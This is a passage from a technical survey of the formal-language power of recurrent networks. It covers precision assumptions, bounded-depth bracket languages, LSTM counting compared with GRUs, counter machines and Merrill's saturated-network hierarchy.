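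The relabelling weakens this conclusion. For example, the even-length palindrome abba becomes ( [ ] ) in bracket form, where the switch from opening to closing brackets marks the midpoint. The original string has no such marker. The proof therefore shows that a network can recognise a bracketed version of every context-free language, which is easier than recognising the language as written.

Such a network can also recognise languages that are not context-free. For example, it can recognise a^n b^n c^n, which no pushdown automaton can, by using separate units to compare the number of a's with the number of b's, and the number of b's with the number of c's.

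### Integer, rational and real weights

With exact arithmetic, the class of languages a network can recognise depends on the kind of numbers used as weights. Siegelmann sets out the correspondence for networks with the function σ:

| Weights | Languages recognised, without a time limit | Languages recognised in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | Regular | Regular |
| Rational numbers | Recursive: some Turing machine always halts with the right answer | P: an ordinary computer can also decide them in polynomial time |
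| Real numbers | All languages | P/poly: as P, but with extra information supplied for each input length |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, up to a constant factor.

The integer case reduces to the finite-automaton theorem even with unlimited precision. The network starts with every unit at 0. Sums and products of whole numbers are whole numbers, and σ turns any whole number into 0 or 1, so every unit holds a single bit at every step. A weight of 1/4 is enough to break this argument, because it lets a unit store a sequence of digits.

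Networks with real-valued weights can do more than any Turing machine. In *Analog computation via neural networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag show that such networks can decide any language in exponential time, and are still stronger than Turing machines in polynomial time. This power comes from information stored in the weights beforehand. Suppose we list all binary strings in order and choose a weight whose kth digit records whether the kth string is in the language. A network could then answer by popping digits until it reached the right one. This takes exponential time because there are 2^n strings of length n. If no Turing machine can decide the language, no algorithm can compute that weight, so the theorem does not show how to build the network.

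Šíma, in *Neural Networks Between Integer and Rational Weights*, examines the large gap between regular languages and those a Turing machine can recognise. In his network every unit holds 0 or 1 except one, which has rational weights and can hold any rational number from 0 to 1. The network is equivalent to a finite automaton with one extra register, whose value is multiplied by the same constant at every step. These networks recognise some languages that are not context-free, but every language they recognise is context-sensitive. With two such units, the network can simulate any Turing machine. Šíma also notes that the results for the activation function σ extend to other functions, including the logistic curve common in practice.

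### Fixed precision with memory that grows

A Turing machine needs unlimited storage, but a network can spread that storage across many numbers instead of keeping it all in the digits of one. A stack of 1,000 symbols in the base-4 code takes 2,000 binary digits, which would fit into 84 numbers of 32 bits. The network only has to use more numbers as the stack grows.

Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, build a memory of this kind. Every unit has fixed precision, and the network adds units when a computation requires more storage and removes them when it requires less. With this memory, 54 units can simulate a universal Turing machine. The finite-automaton theorem does not apply to this network because it assumes a fixed number of stored values.

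Errors can still grow in a network with added storage. Popping multiplies both the stack's value and any error in it by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten pops. The 1992 proof avoids this because its arithmetic is exact. Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine*, design a stack whose operations they prove to be stable, meaning that small errors do not build up, and join two of these stacks end to end to make a tape. They say that their automata can therefore handle strings of any length, and that Siegelmann and Sontag's result does not guarantee this. Their stack is also differentiable, so gradient descent can train a network that uses it. Experiments on networks with a stack or a tape can test whether training finds a good solution.

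### Arithmetic as part of the model

The same kind of network is Turing-complete under one set of assumptions and finite-state under another. Korsky and Berwick similarly prove that simple networks recognise only regular languages at fixed precision but can also recognise correctly nested brackets at unlimited precision. Nowak and colleagues argue that such results are consistent because they concern different mathematical objects. They treat the arithmetic as part of the model because a recurrent network is not fully defined until its arithmetic is specified.

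An arithmetic model can be defined by the set of numbers it can store, the operations on them and the rule for rounding results back into the set. The order of operations also has to be fixed. Under this definition, "a simple recurrent network with tanh units" does not specify a single machine, because the same formulas describe different machines in exact rational numbers, 32-bit floating point and 8-bit integers.

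Many papers prove a theorem for exact numbers and treat rounding as a small error. Nowak and colleagues object that rounding can invalidate steps of the proof. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof chains many operations, each of which must exactly undo or extend the previous ones. According to Nowak and colleagues, that construction cannot recognise even all the regular languages when run in floating point with a fixed order of operations.

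A construction that is Turing-complete in exact arithmetic can lose even the abilities of a finite automaton once a computer rounds its values. Parity is an example, since both a finite automaton and a Turing machine can easily decide it. In the 1992 construction, the network pushes the whole string onto a stack before it starts to compute. In 32-bit arithmetic, a string of thirteen 1s produces a stack value of exactly 1, and so does a string of fourteen, because 1/4 + 3/4 is 1 again. The simulated machine starts from the same tape in both cases, so it cannot give the different answers that parity requires. If it works by popping symbols until the stack is empty, it never gives an answer. The two-unit threshold network for parity still works in 32-bit arithmetic because its values are always 0 or 1.

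Rounding and overflow can also let a network do things it could not do with exact arithmetic. Adding 1 to an 8-bit unsigned integer that holds 255 returns it to 0, so the integer can count in cycles of 256 forever without error. With exact arithmetic, repeatedly adding 1 never returns to the starting value. Nowak and colleagues' main case study, on state-space models, depends on this difference.

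The argument by Nowak and colleagues also affects proofs that an architecture cannot do something. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that recurrent networks with no nonlinear function f cannot simulate every finite automaton. Nowak and colleagues reply that this proof lets the computer evaluate the calculation for the whole string out of sequence order. If each update must finish before the next begins, the arithmetic can supply the missing nonlinearity. For example, a number format that clips values to its largest and smallest numbers behaves much like σ. They show that with suitable arithmetic of this kind, networks whose equations look linear can simulate any finite automaton.

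Nowak and colleagues leave open which arithmetic best describes the language models in use. Their theorems cover only finite sets of numbers, so every language in their account is at most regular. They also ask only whether suitable weights exist, not whether gradient descent would find them.

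## Brackets nested to a limited depth

The finite-state theorem applies to any machine with a fixed amount of memory. A laptop stores a fixed number of bits, so it is also a finite automaton, yet it matches brackets without trouble. According to Sedgewick and Wayne's textbook *Computer Science*, modelling a computer with 1 GB of memory this way takes more than 2^1,000,000,000 states. Any fixed limit on a pushdown automaton's stack or a Turing machine's tape also reduces it to a finite automaton, which *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) describes as a collapse of the Chomsky hierarchy. An appendix to *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) points out that if every machine has bounded memory, no architecture can recognise a non-regular language.

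Limiting the length of the strings also makes the language regular. Every finite set of strings is regular, because an automaton can have a separate state for each way a string might begin. Any test uses strings below some length, so some finite automaton would pass it. It is therefore unclear what the theorem implies about recurrent networks in particular.

### A program and its memory

One reply, from the blogger egdaylight, is that a laptop is a physical object, while finite automata and Turing machines are mathematical models of it. Egdaylight adds that neither model is better in general, since the choice depends on the engineering task. In the online debate *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent*, one participant who takes the definitions strictly objects that a Turing machine's program never runs out of tape, and that nobody can build a computer with that property.

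The strict reading is correct, but it leaves out a practical difference between laptops and networks. An ordinary program for checking brackets puts each opening bracket on a stack, so the same program can handle brackets nested twice as deeply on a computer with twice the memory. The Turing machine is a useful model here because it separates a finite program from its storage.

A recurrent network stores information in its hidden vector, and each unit added to that vector adds a row and a column to the matrix W, whose entries someone has to set or train. The theorem's limit therefore applies to a particular network until someone changes its weights. How much that limit matters depends on how many states the task requires. The regular languages include parity, which needs two states, and languages that need as many states as the laptop has, 2^1,000,000,000.

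### Counting the states

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, studied a family of languages that are all regular but need finite automata of different sizes. Dyck-(k,m) contains the correctly nested strings of k types of bracket in which no more than m brackets are ever open at once. With two types and a limit of two, ( [ ] ) belongs to the language and ( ( ( ) ) ) does not. The strings have no maximum length, since a new group of brackets can start whenever an old one closes.

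To recognise these strings, a machine must store the list of brackets that are still open, in order. With k = 2 kinds of bracket and a depth limit of m = 3, there is one empty list, two lists of one bracket, four of two and eight of three, which makes 15. An automaton needs a state for each list and one more for strings that already contain an error. In general there are 1 + k + k² + … + k^m lists, so for k ≥ 2 the number of states grows exponentially with the depth limit.

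The general method of turning an automaton into a network uses one unit for each pair of a symbol and a state, so the number of units grows in the same way. The table compares this network with the LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues construct by hand.

| | k = 2, m = 3 | k = 128, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of open brackets | 15 | 34,630,287,489 |
| Units, with one per symbol and state | 64 | About 8.9 trillion |
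| Units in the hand-built LSTM | 6 | 100 |
| Fewest bits any machine could use | 4 | 36 |

### A stack in the hidden vector

The saving comes from storing the list itself instead of a single label for the whole list. Hewitt and colleagues divide the LSTM's memory cells into m slots, each with room for one bracket, and fill them from the first slot upwards. With three slots, the string ( [ ] goes like this:

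| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | What the gates do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | empty | empty | Input gate opens slot 1 |
| [ | ( | [ | empty | Input gate opens slot 2 |
| ( | ( | [ | ( | Input gate opens slot 3 |
| ) | ( | [ | empty | Forget gate clears slot 3 |
| ] | ( | empty | empty | Forget gate clears slot 2 |

The output gate lets only the last filled slot through to the hidden vector. The other gates use this vector to determine where to write or erase at the next step. The vector is also enough to predict what can come next: the matching closing bracket is always possible, an opening bracket is possible unless the last filled slot is slot m, and the string may end only if every slot is empty.

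A simple recurrent network has no gates and uses the same matrix W at every step. It keeps the most recent bracket in slot 1, so an opening bracket must move everything down one slot and a closing bracket must move everything up one. The network has two copies of the slots and computes one move in each. The input symbol then adds a large negative number to the copy with the wrong move, which sets that copy to 0. Korsky and Berwick use the same trick to choose between multiplying and dividing, but their construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, while here every unit holds 0 or 1. The simple network needs twice as many units as the LSTM.

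The last step is to encode each bracket compactly. With one unit per type, a slot for 128 types would need 128 units, whereas a binary code needs only 7 bits. The output layer has to identify the type from a weighted sum of those bits, but adding up only the bits that should be 1 can give two types the same total. For example, the code 01 has a 1 only in its second bit, and 11 has a 1 there too. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by also storing every bit's opposite, so that the sum equals the number of matching bits and is highest only for the right type. Including a few constant entries, a slot for 128 types takes 20 units, and five slots take 100.

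The opposites are unnecessary because a negative output weight can penalise a 1 where there should be a 0. In *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) leave them out and reduce the simple network for k = 128 and m = 5 from 200 units to 80.

### Why less memory cannot work

As with the a's in a^n b^n, two different lists of open brackets cannot share a state, because they need different endings. For example, ( [ can end with ] ), and ( ( can end with ) ). There are k^m lists of exactly m brackets, so the machine needs at least m log2 k bits of memory, whatever its update rule. Including the shorter lists gives the slightly higher figures in the table.

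If each unit holds p bits, a network needs at least (m log2 k)/p units. Hewitt and colleagues call their networks optimal because the number of units also grows as m log k, though it exceeds the minimum by a constant factor. In principle, two 32-bit numbers can hold the 36 bits that the larger example requires, but a network would then have to unpack individual digits at each step.

### Training at the predicted size

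Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs with exactly the number of units their formula gives, using 2, 8, 32 and 128 bracket types with depth limits of 3 and 5. They tested on strings up to twice as long as the longest in training. After training on 20 million symbols, the error was below 10^−4 in every setting.

The networks could not have done this by memorising states. With 128 bracket types, the training data contained only about 0.03% of the possible lists of open brackets, and only 31% of the lists in the test strings had appeared in training. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the LSTMs learned something like stack operations, but did not look inside the networks to check.

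The test measured only whether the network confidently predicted the type of a closing bracket, given that one came next. Recognition also requires detecting when the string can end and when the depth limit has been reached, which the test did not measure. The test strings were longer than the training strings but no more deeply nested. LSTMs trained on brackets without a depth limit do much worse.

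### Size as a second measure

Svete and colleagues show that the same compression works without nesting, so it isn't evidence that recurrent networks are especially suited to nested structure. One example is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. With n = 5 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an automaton needs 10,000^4 = 10^16 states to remember the last four words. A recurrent network can store them in 56 units, as four slots of 14 bits, and shift them along by one slot at each step.

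Both examples compress well because their states have parts that change in a regular way. An arbitrary automaton need not have such a pattern, and Indyk showed that some automata need about √|Q| units. Compression can also fail when the probabilities in different contexts are unrelated, as it does for other probabilistic automata. If each of the 10^16 contexts had its own unrelated set of next-word probabilities, 56 units would not be enough.

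Ranking machines by size can reverse their ranking by the class of languages they recognise. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, reread their whole input instead of carrying a fixed state along it. At fixed precision they recognise fewer languages than recurrent networks do. Yet Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some languages a transformer can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent recurrent network, and doubly exponentially smaller than any equivalent automaton. In their proof, a transformer of size polynomial in N uses attention to check a counter that runs up to about 2^(2^N).

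This compactness makes the transformers harder to analyse. Following an automaton's transitions from the start state quickly shows whether it accepts any string at all. For these transformers, under standard assumptions, any algorithm that always answers the same question correctly needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### How deeply people nest clauses

Hewitt and colleagues chose a depth limit because human sentences seem to have one. The limit applies to centre-embedding, in which one clause interrupts another that has to be finished afterwards. In "the rat the cat chased escaped", the listener has to remember the rat until "escaped" arrives. "The cat chased the rat that ate the malt" also has a clause inside a clause, but nothing is left unfinished. Sentences of this second kind can grow without limit and still form a regular language.

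Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. The deepest had three levels, and almost none of the 119 came from speech. Linguists like to quote "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", but no sentence of that type occurred in the data.

*On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019), a much larger study, found no depth at which embedding suddenly stops, but this is compatible with a limit of three on centre-embedding. The study ran automatic parsers over Wikipedia and news text in 17 languages without separating centre-embedding from clauses added at the end, and some of its deepest cases were badly processed text such as tables. Even clauses added at the end quickly become rare with depth. In the data behind *Multiple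 final embedding of clauses*, each further level, down to the fourth or fifth, is about a seventh as frequent as the one before.

Kornai concludes in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy* that natural languages are regular. He estimates that a language has at most 10^4 classes of words and that any unfinished sentence can end within four more words. An automaton then needs at most (10^4)^4 = 10^16 useful states, and 54 bits are enough to number them. The second estimate already assumes limited nesting, because each interrupted clause needs at least one more word to finish it. So the figure indicates how large an automaton for English would be if English is regular, but it is not independent evidence that English is regular.

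### The case for an unbounded grammar

Chomsky objected to a capped, finite-state grammar of English because of its size. He showed that a sentence with m nested dependencies, such as "if" with "then", requires at least 2^m states, and he described the assumption that languages are infinite as a way to simplify their description.

Huybregts (2019), in *Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach*, defends the same position by distinguishing competence, the system of rules in a speaker's mind, from performance, what the speaker does with it under limits of memory and time. On this view, unboundedness is a property of the rules, and no collection of finite sentences can refute it. Huybregts argues that a cap makes a grammar more complicated. Two rules generate every string of a's, while his grammar for the strings of one to five a's has nine. The example is not ideal,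 because listing the five strings takes only five rules and both languages are regular.

A context-free grammar for unlimited nesting of 128 bracket types needs 129 rules, one for each type and one for the empty string. A grammar can cap the depth at five by giving each level its own copy of the rules, for a total of 646. The cap makes the language regular, so a finite automaton can also recognise it, but that automaton has over 34 billion states.

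That argument supports describing English with nested rules, but it doesn't show that English is infinite. In *Just how big are natural languages*, Langendoen reviews the arguments and agrees with Pullum and Scholz that the question is open. *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) treats infinity as a modelling choice and warns of circular reasoning, in which linguists infer infinity from recursive rules and then use it to justify the rules.

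The construction by Hewitt and colleagues needs 150 LSTM units to handle 100,000 bracket types, about as many as a large vocabulary has words, nested up to three deep. Networks in practical use are larger than that, so, given the corpus evidence, the finite-state theorem cannot explain their mistakes on ordinary nested sentences.

The memory needed to recognise a language stays bounded as inputs get longer only if the language is regular. Parity needs one bit at any length, while brackets without a depth limit need more bits as the nesting gets deeper. Among non-regular languages, memory grows at very different rates. With one type of bracket, a machine only has to count the open brackets, so a depth of one million takes 20 bits, which fit in a single 32-bit number. With two types, it has to store their types in order, and the same depth takes about a million bits, or more than 31,000 such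 numbers.

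## Counting in an LSTM's memory cells

To recognise a language with one bracket type, a network must keep count of the open brackets, and an LSTM can hold that count in one memory cell. A GRU, which researchers often treat as nearly equivalent to an LSTM, has no unit that can count in the same way. Weiss and colleagues traced the difference to one equation in each network's update.

### Adding and averaging

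At each step the LSTM computes three gates and a candidate vector from the current symbol x_t and the previous hidden vector, then updates its memory cells and its hidden vector:

f_t = logistic(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f)

i_t = logistic(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i)

o_t = logistic(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o)

c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_(t−1) + b_c)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

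Here f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, c̃ is the candidate, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The GRU has an update gate z, a reset gate r and no separate cells:

z_t = logistic(W_z x_t + U_z h_(t−1) + b_z)

r_t = logistic(W_r x_t + U_r h_(t−1) + b_r)

h̃_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t ⊙ h_(t−1)) + b_h)

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

If an LSTM's forget and input gates are both 1, the cell update becomes c_t = c_(t−1) + c̃_t. The cell then counts if the candidate is +1 for each a and −1 for each b. Suitable weights are 10 from a to the candidate, −10 from b to the candidate, a bias of 20 in each gate and 0 everywhere else. In exact arithmetic tanh(10) and logistic(20) fall just short of 1, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 1. On aaabbb the cell goes like this:

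| Symbol read | Candidate | Cell | Hidden value, tanh(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| a | +1 | 2 | 0.964 |
| a | +1 | 3 | 0.995 |
| b | −1 | 2 | 0.964 |
| b | −1 | 1 | 0.762 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The output layer can detect from the hidden value when the count is back at 0, but large counts give nearly identical hidden values. For example, tanh(20) and tanh(21) both round to 1, so only the cell's value distinguishes twenty a's from twenty-one.

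The GRU's last line is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, because z and 1 − z add up to 1, so the new value lies between the two. The hidden vector starts at 0 and the candidate lies between −1 and 1, so every unit stays in that range. To keep all of the old value, z must be 1, which gives the candidate a weight of 0. The LSTM's forget and input gates are separate, so it can keep all of the old value and still add to it. Weiss and colleagues note that an LSTM loses this ability if its input gate always equals 1 − f.

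A GRU can still record a count as a shrinking fraction. If a unit starts at 1, and every a sets z to 1/2 and the candidate to 0, then n a's leave the value 2^−n. Weiss and colleagues point out that the network cannot reverse this operation, so the b's need a separate counter. The gate also has to stay at exactly 1/2, whereas an LSTM's counting gates only need a large input, and small changes in a large input barely affect the gate's value.

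A simple recurrent network can count by updating a unit's value h to tanh(h + w) for each a and tanh(h − w) for each b, where w is a small step. With w = 0.0001, tanh distorts the total so little that after 100 a's and 100 b's the unit is only about a sixth of a step from 0. After 200 of each, it is more than two and a half steps from 0, and it is already close to 0 after 197 b's. A smaller w postpones the error but does not prevent it. ReLU units have no upper limit, so a simple network can use them to count a's in one unit and b's in another, but such networks are notoriously hard to train.

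Storing the count in binary, with one digit per unit, would use the limited range more efficiently. Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer simple network cannot do this for three or more digits. Suppose a positive unit represents 1, a negative unit represents 0, one symbol raises the count and another lowers it. The previous state contributes the same amount whichever symbol is read, so the two symbols' inputs to a unit before tanh always differ by the same amount. From 1 (001 in binary), the count goes up to 010 or down to 000, so the middle unit must receive the larger input from the "up" symbol. From 3 (011), it goes up to 100 or down to 010, so the middle unit must receive the smaller input from the "up" symbol. No fixed difference satisfies both conditions. The network can still count to any fixed limit with one unit for each pair of a symbol and a state, but that takes far more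 units.

### Counter machines

Weiss and colleagues compare the LSTM to a counter machine, which is a finite automaton with one or more whole-number counters. With unlimited running time, two counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine. The comparison with LSTMs therefore allows one step per input symbol, as in a trained network. Their simplified counter machine has:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the start state
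- k counters, all starting at 0
- an update rule that, for each input symbol, adds 1 to each counter, subtracts 1, resets it to 0 or leaves it alone
- a transition function that takes the state, the symbol and whether each counter is 0, and returns the next state
- a set of accepting combinations, each giving a state and which counters are 0

To recognise a^n b^n, the machine needs one counter and three states, one for reading a's, one for reading b's and one for errors. It adds 1 to the counter for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. If an a follows a b, the machine moves permanently to the error state, so it rejects abab even though the count ends at 0. It accepts if it finishes in the state for reading b's with the counter at 0.

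With a second counter, an LSTM can also recognise a^n b^n c^n. Each a raises the first counter, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second. On aabbcc the counters go through (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Strings made of equal blocks of m different letters need m − 1 counters. A pushdown automaton cannot recognise a^n b^n c^n, so in this respect counters are more powerful than a stack.

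A simplified counter machine cannot recognise the palindromes that consist of a string of a's and b's, a marker x, and the same string in reverse, such as abxba. A pushdown automaton can, by putting the letters before x on its stack and matching them with the letters after x as it takes them off. After n symbols, a simplified counter machine with |Q| states and k counters has at most |Q|(2n + 1)^k possible configurations, because each counter lies between −n and n. With three states and two counters, that makes 1,587 configurations after 11 symbols, but there are 2,048 strings of 11 a's and b's. Two of these strings, u and v, must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration. The machine then gives the same answer for u x u-reversed, which is a palindrome, and v x u-reversed, which is not. Adding states or counters only increases the length at which this happens.

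Counter languages include some languages that are not context-free and exclude some that are, so they do not correspond to a level of the Chomsky hierarchy. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) proves that the intersection of two counter languages is also a counter language, because one machine can run the counters for both side by side. Context-free languages do not have this property. For example, a machine with one stack can check that a string of a's, then b's, then c's has as many a's as b's, or as many b's as c's, but not both.

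Merrill also shows that the simplified machine is weaker than the general counter machine, which can change its counters by any fixed amount, chosen according to its state. The general machine recognises a^m b^2m by adding 2 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. The simplified machine changes a counter by at most 1 for each a or b, so it can check for as many b's as a's, but not for twice as many. LSTMs can go beyond the simplified machine. In a^n b a^n, the count must go up for each a before the b and down for each a after it, and Weiss and colleagues observed that a trained LSTM can do this.

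Even a general counter machine cannot evaluate some expressions whose form it can check. Merrill's example is a language of Boolean expressions with the operator written first, such as ∨ 0 1 for "0 or 1". The machine adds 1 to a counter for each operator and subtracts 1 for each value, and the expression is complete when the counter first reaches −1. To evaluate an expression that begins with p operators, the machine must remember which of 2^p possible operator sequences it read. It has too few configurations for that, as with palindromes.

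### Two meanings of "finite precision"

Weiss and colleagues describe their LSTMs as having finite precision and conclude that these networks can count without limit. The finite-automaton theorem implies that an LSTM with fixed precision cannot recognise a^n b^n at every length. Both statements are correct because they are based on different assumptions about precision.

In the 2018 paper, finite precision rules out constructions like Siegelmann and Sontag's, which store a whole stack in the digits of one fraction. It does not limit the size of the number in a cell, so a counter can grow with the length of the string. Counting to n takes about log2 n bits, so the storage a cell needs also grows, though slowly. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, makes this assumption explicit by allowing each value a number of bits proportional to log n on strings of length n. The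 finite-automaton theorem allows no growth in storage, and under that assumption an LSTM is a finite-state machine, as a GRU is.

The phrase has confused readers of the paper. A summary page at the Technion, where two of the three researchers worked, says the paper proves that every fixed-precision recurrent network, including the LSTM, recognises only regular languages. That statement is true, but the paper's main theoretical result is that LSTMs can count, which makes them stronger than GRUs.

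In 32-bit arithmetic, an LSTM cell can still count up to 2^24 in steps of 1. A GRU unit can take about 2.1 billion distinct values between −1 and 1, but its update does not move through them in even steps.

### Training networks to count

Simple recurrent networks learned to count before LSTMs did. Rodríguez, Wiles and Elman showed in 1999 that such a network could process a simple context-free language by counting up and down. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) extended this to tasks in which the network also had to copy and store counts. But early networks did not generalise far. When Bodén and Wiles trained a different recurrent architecture on a^n b^n c^n up to n = 10, it processed strings correctly up to n = 12 in only 8% of trials.

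In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), Gers and Schmidhuber reported that LSTMs outperformed these earlier networks and were, to their knowledge, the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language, a^n b^n c^n. According to *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018), Gers and Schmidhuber trained each network on strings with n from 1 to some threshold until it predicted all of them correctly, then tested it on larger n. One hidden unit was enough for a^n b^n and two for a^n b^n c^n. The cell values and gates showed that the networks were counting up and down.

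In the follow-up paper *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested how far LSTMs with two memory cells could count on a^n b^n c^n. They trained the networks from ten different sets of initial weights. With ordinary gradient descent and training strings up to n = 10, the networks were correct up to n = 28 on average, and the best reached 52. Training up to n = 40 was enough for correct behaviour up to n = 500, the largest value tested.

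Gers and colleagues then replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which bases each weight update on all the data seen so far rather than only the latest error signal, and changed nothing else. They again trained the networks up to n = 10. With one setting of the filter, the networks were correct up to n = 434 on average and n = 2,743 at best. With another setting, one network was correct up to n = 10,000 (strings of 30,000 symbols), the longest length tested. Every network had the same two cells, so the large gap in performance came from training, not memory.

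In these networks, one cell compared the a's with the b's and the other compared the b's with the c's. Each cell's steps up were slightly smaller than its steps down, so its value crossed 0 on the last matching symbol. This scheme fails on long strings unless the steps are almost equal. With steps of 0.999 up and 1 down, for example, the value crosses 0 on the last b only if n is below 1,000.

To compare LSTMs with GRUs, Weiss and colleagues trained single-layer networks with 10 units to recognise a^n b^n with n up to 100 and a^n b^n c^n with n up to 50. They trained until the networks classified a separate development set perfectly or almost perfectly.

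| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | Correct up to about n = 256, then rejects a^n b^n and accepts a^n b^(n+1) | Also accepts a^n b^(n+1) above n = 38 and a^n b^(n+2) above 97; rejects a^n b^n above 198 |
| a^n b^n c^n | Correct up to about n = 100, then also accepts a^n b^(n+1) c^n; rejects a^n b^n c^n above 120 | Already accepts a^9 b^10 c^12; rejects a^n b^n c^n above 63 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 test strings, a^n b^n | 100% | 87.0% |
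| Accuracy on 1,000 test strings, a^n b^n c^n | 98.6% | 86.9% |

Each test string was either in the language or close to it, with every block within about two symbols of a common length n. For a^n b^n, n was at most 200, so the LSTM's perfect score does not cover the lengths at which it fails.

Weiss and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal values. On a^1000 b^1000, the LSTM gave the wrong answer but was clearly still using particular cells to count. On a^n b^n c^n, two cells acted as the two counters of the machine described above. The GRU's values were much harder to interpret.

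The LSTM's errors came from gates that were not fully open. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. Each matched pair leaves 0.01, so after 100 a's and 100 b's the cell still holds 1 and needs another b to return to about 0. Accepting a^n b^(n+1) is the same kind of error.

The drift in the trained network must have been smaller than in this example. If the network treated any count within half a step of 0 as balanced, a first error after n = 256 would correspond to a drift of about 0.002 steps per pair. At n = 100 the drift would total only a fifth of a step, so the development strings would not have revealed it. An LSTM with the weights given earlier has no drift until its cell reaches 2^24, so the early failure came from the trained weights.

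Limited memory did not directly cause the GRU's errors. Ten 32-bit units have up to 2^320 states, and an automaton needs only 202 to accept a^n b^n up to n = 100. But a bounded update makes a good solution harder to represent and to find.

### Ranking architectures by memory

In a 2019 paper, Merrill built on the difference between LSTMs and GRUs to rank architectures. To remove the effects of small, precise values, Merrill multiplied all the weights by a number that grows without limit. In the limit, gates become exactly 0 or 1, and tanh outputs −1 or 1 unless its input is exactly 0. Merrill and colleagues later called such networks saturated.

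In a saturated GRU, a gate either keeps a unit's old value or replaces it with the candidate, so the unit can hold only −1, 0 or 1. An LSTM cell can also add the candidate to its old value, so after n symbols it can hold any whole number from −n to n. After 1,000 symbols, two GRU units have at most 9 combinations of values, while two LSTM cells have up to 2001², or about 4 million. Each architecture's usable memory grows as follows. The figure for networks with a stack comes from Merrill's 2021 survey.

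| Saturated architecture | Bits of memory after n symbols | Languages it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network with tanh, or GRU | Constant | Exactly the regular languages |
| LSTM | Proportional to log n | All the simplified counter languages, and at most those that one pass with about log n bits can recognise |
| Network with a stack | Proportional to n | Includes languages that need a record of the whole input, such as palindromes |

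Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, found that what a network can compute depends on more than its amount of memory. They compared the LSTM with the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a faster variant whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols and not on the hidden vector. The QRNN's cells can also count, so it has memory proportional to log n, but its updates cannot depend on the count.

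An LSTM can count by adding to and subtracting from its memory cells. In the hand-designed LSTM of Merrill and colleagues, one cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, but its input gate closes if it reads a b when the count is already 0. The cell therefore holds the surplus of a's and never goes below 0. A second cell holds any surplus of b's, and a third records whether an a has followed a b. The network accepts a string as a^n b^n if the three cells sum to 0, which a single threshold can test.

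This ability matters for recognising strings that begin with a^n b^n, for some n above 0, and may continue with any a's and b's. The network has to detect when the count returns to 0 and store that information while it reads the rest. Merrill and colleagues prove that a single-layer QRNN cannot do this, no matter how powerful the layers that read its final state are.

The proof takes three repetitions of a^j b^j, with j greater than the length of the window of symbols that the gates read, and moves one b from the end of the first block to the end of the second. The new string no longer begins with a^n b^n for any n, but it contains the same windows in a different order. A cell that is never reset reaches the same total on both strings, because the order of additions doesn't matter. If some window resets a cell, the cell's last reset comes in the ending that the strings share, so its final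 value is also the same. The network therefore finishes both strings in the same state.

Merrill and colleagues also trained unsaturated networks on strings of up to 64 symbols and tested them at lengths of up to 2,048. An appendix corrects the original experiments, which mistakenly used a weaker version of the QRNN. In the corrected results, the LSTM and a two-layer QRNN were similarly accurate at every length on the language of strings that start with a^n b^n, and a single-layer QRNN did worse, as predicted. Merrill and colleagues stress accuracy on longer strings because a finite-state model can do well at the training length, where test strings rarely produce a count that did not occur in training.

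Reversing a string requires a record of the whole input. In Merrill's 2019 experiments, an LSTM trained on strings of about 10 symbols reversed new strings of that length with 94.0% accuracy, and adding attention, which lets a network look back at its earlier states, raised this to 100%. On strings of about 50 symbols, accuracy was 51.6% without attention and 51.7% with it. Attention gave the network enough memory, but the network did not learn a method that worked at greater lengths. In an earlier experiment by Hao and colleagues, a network with a stack reversed the longer strings perfectly.

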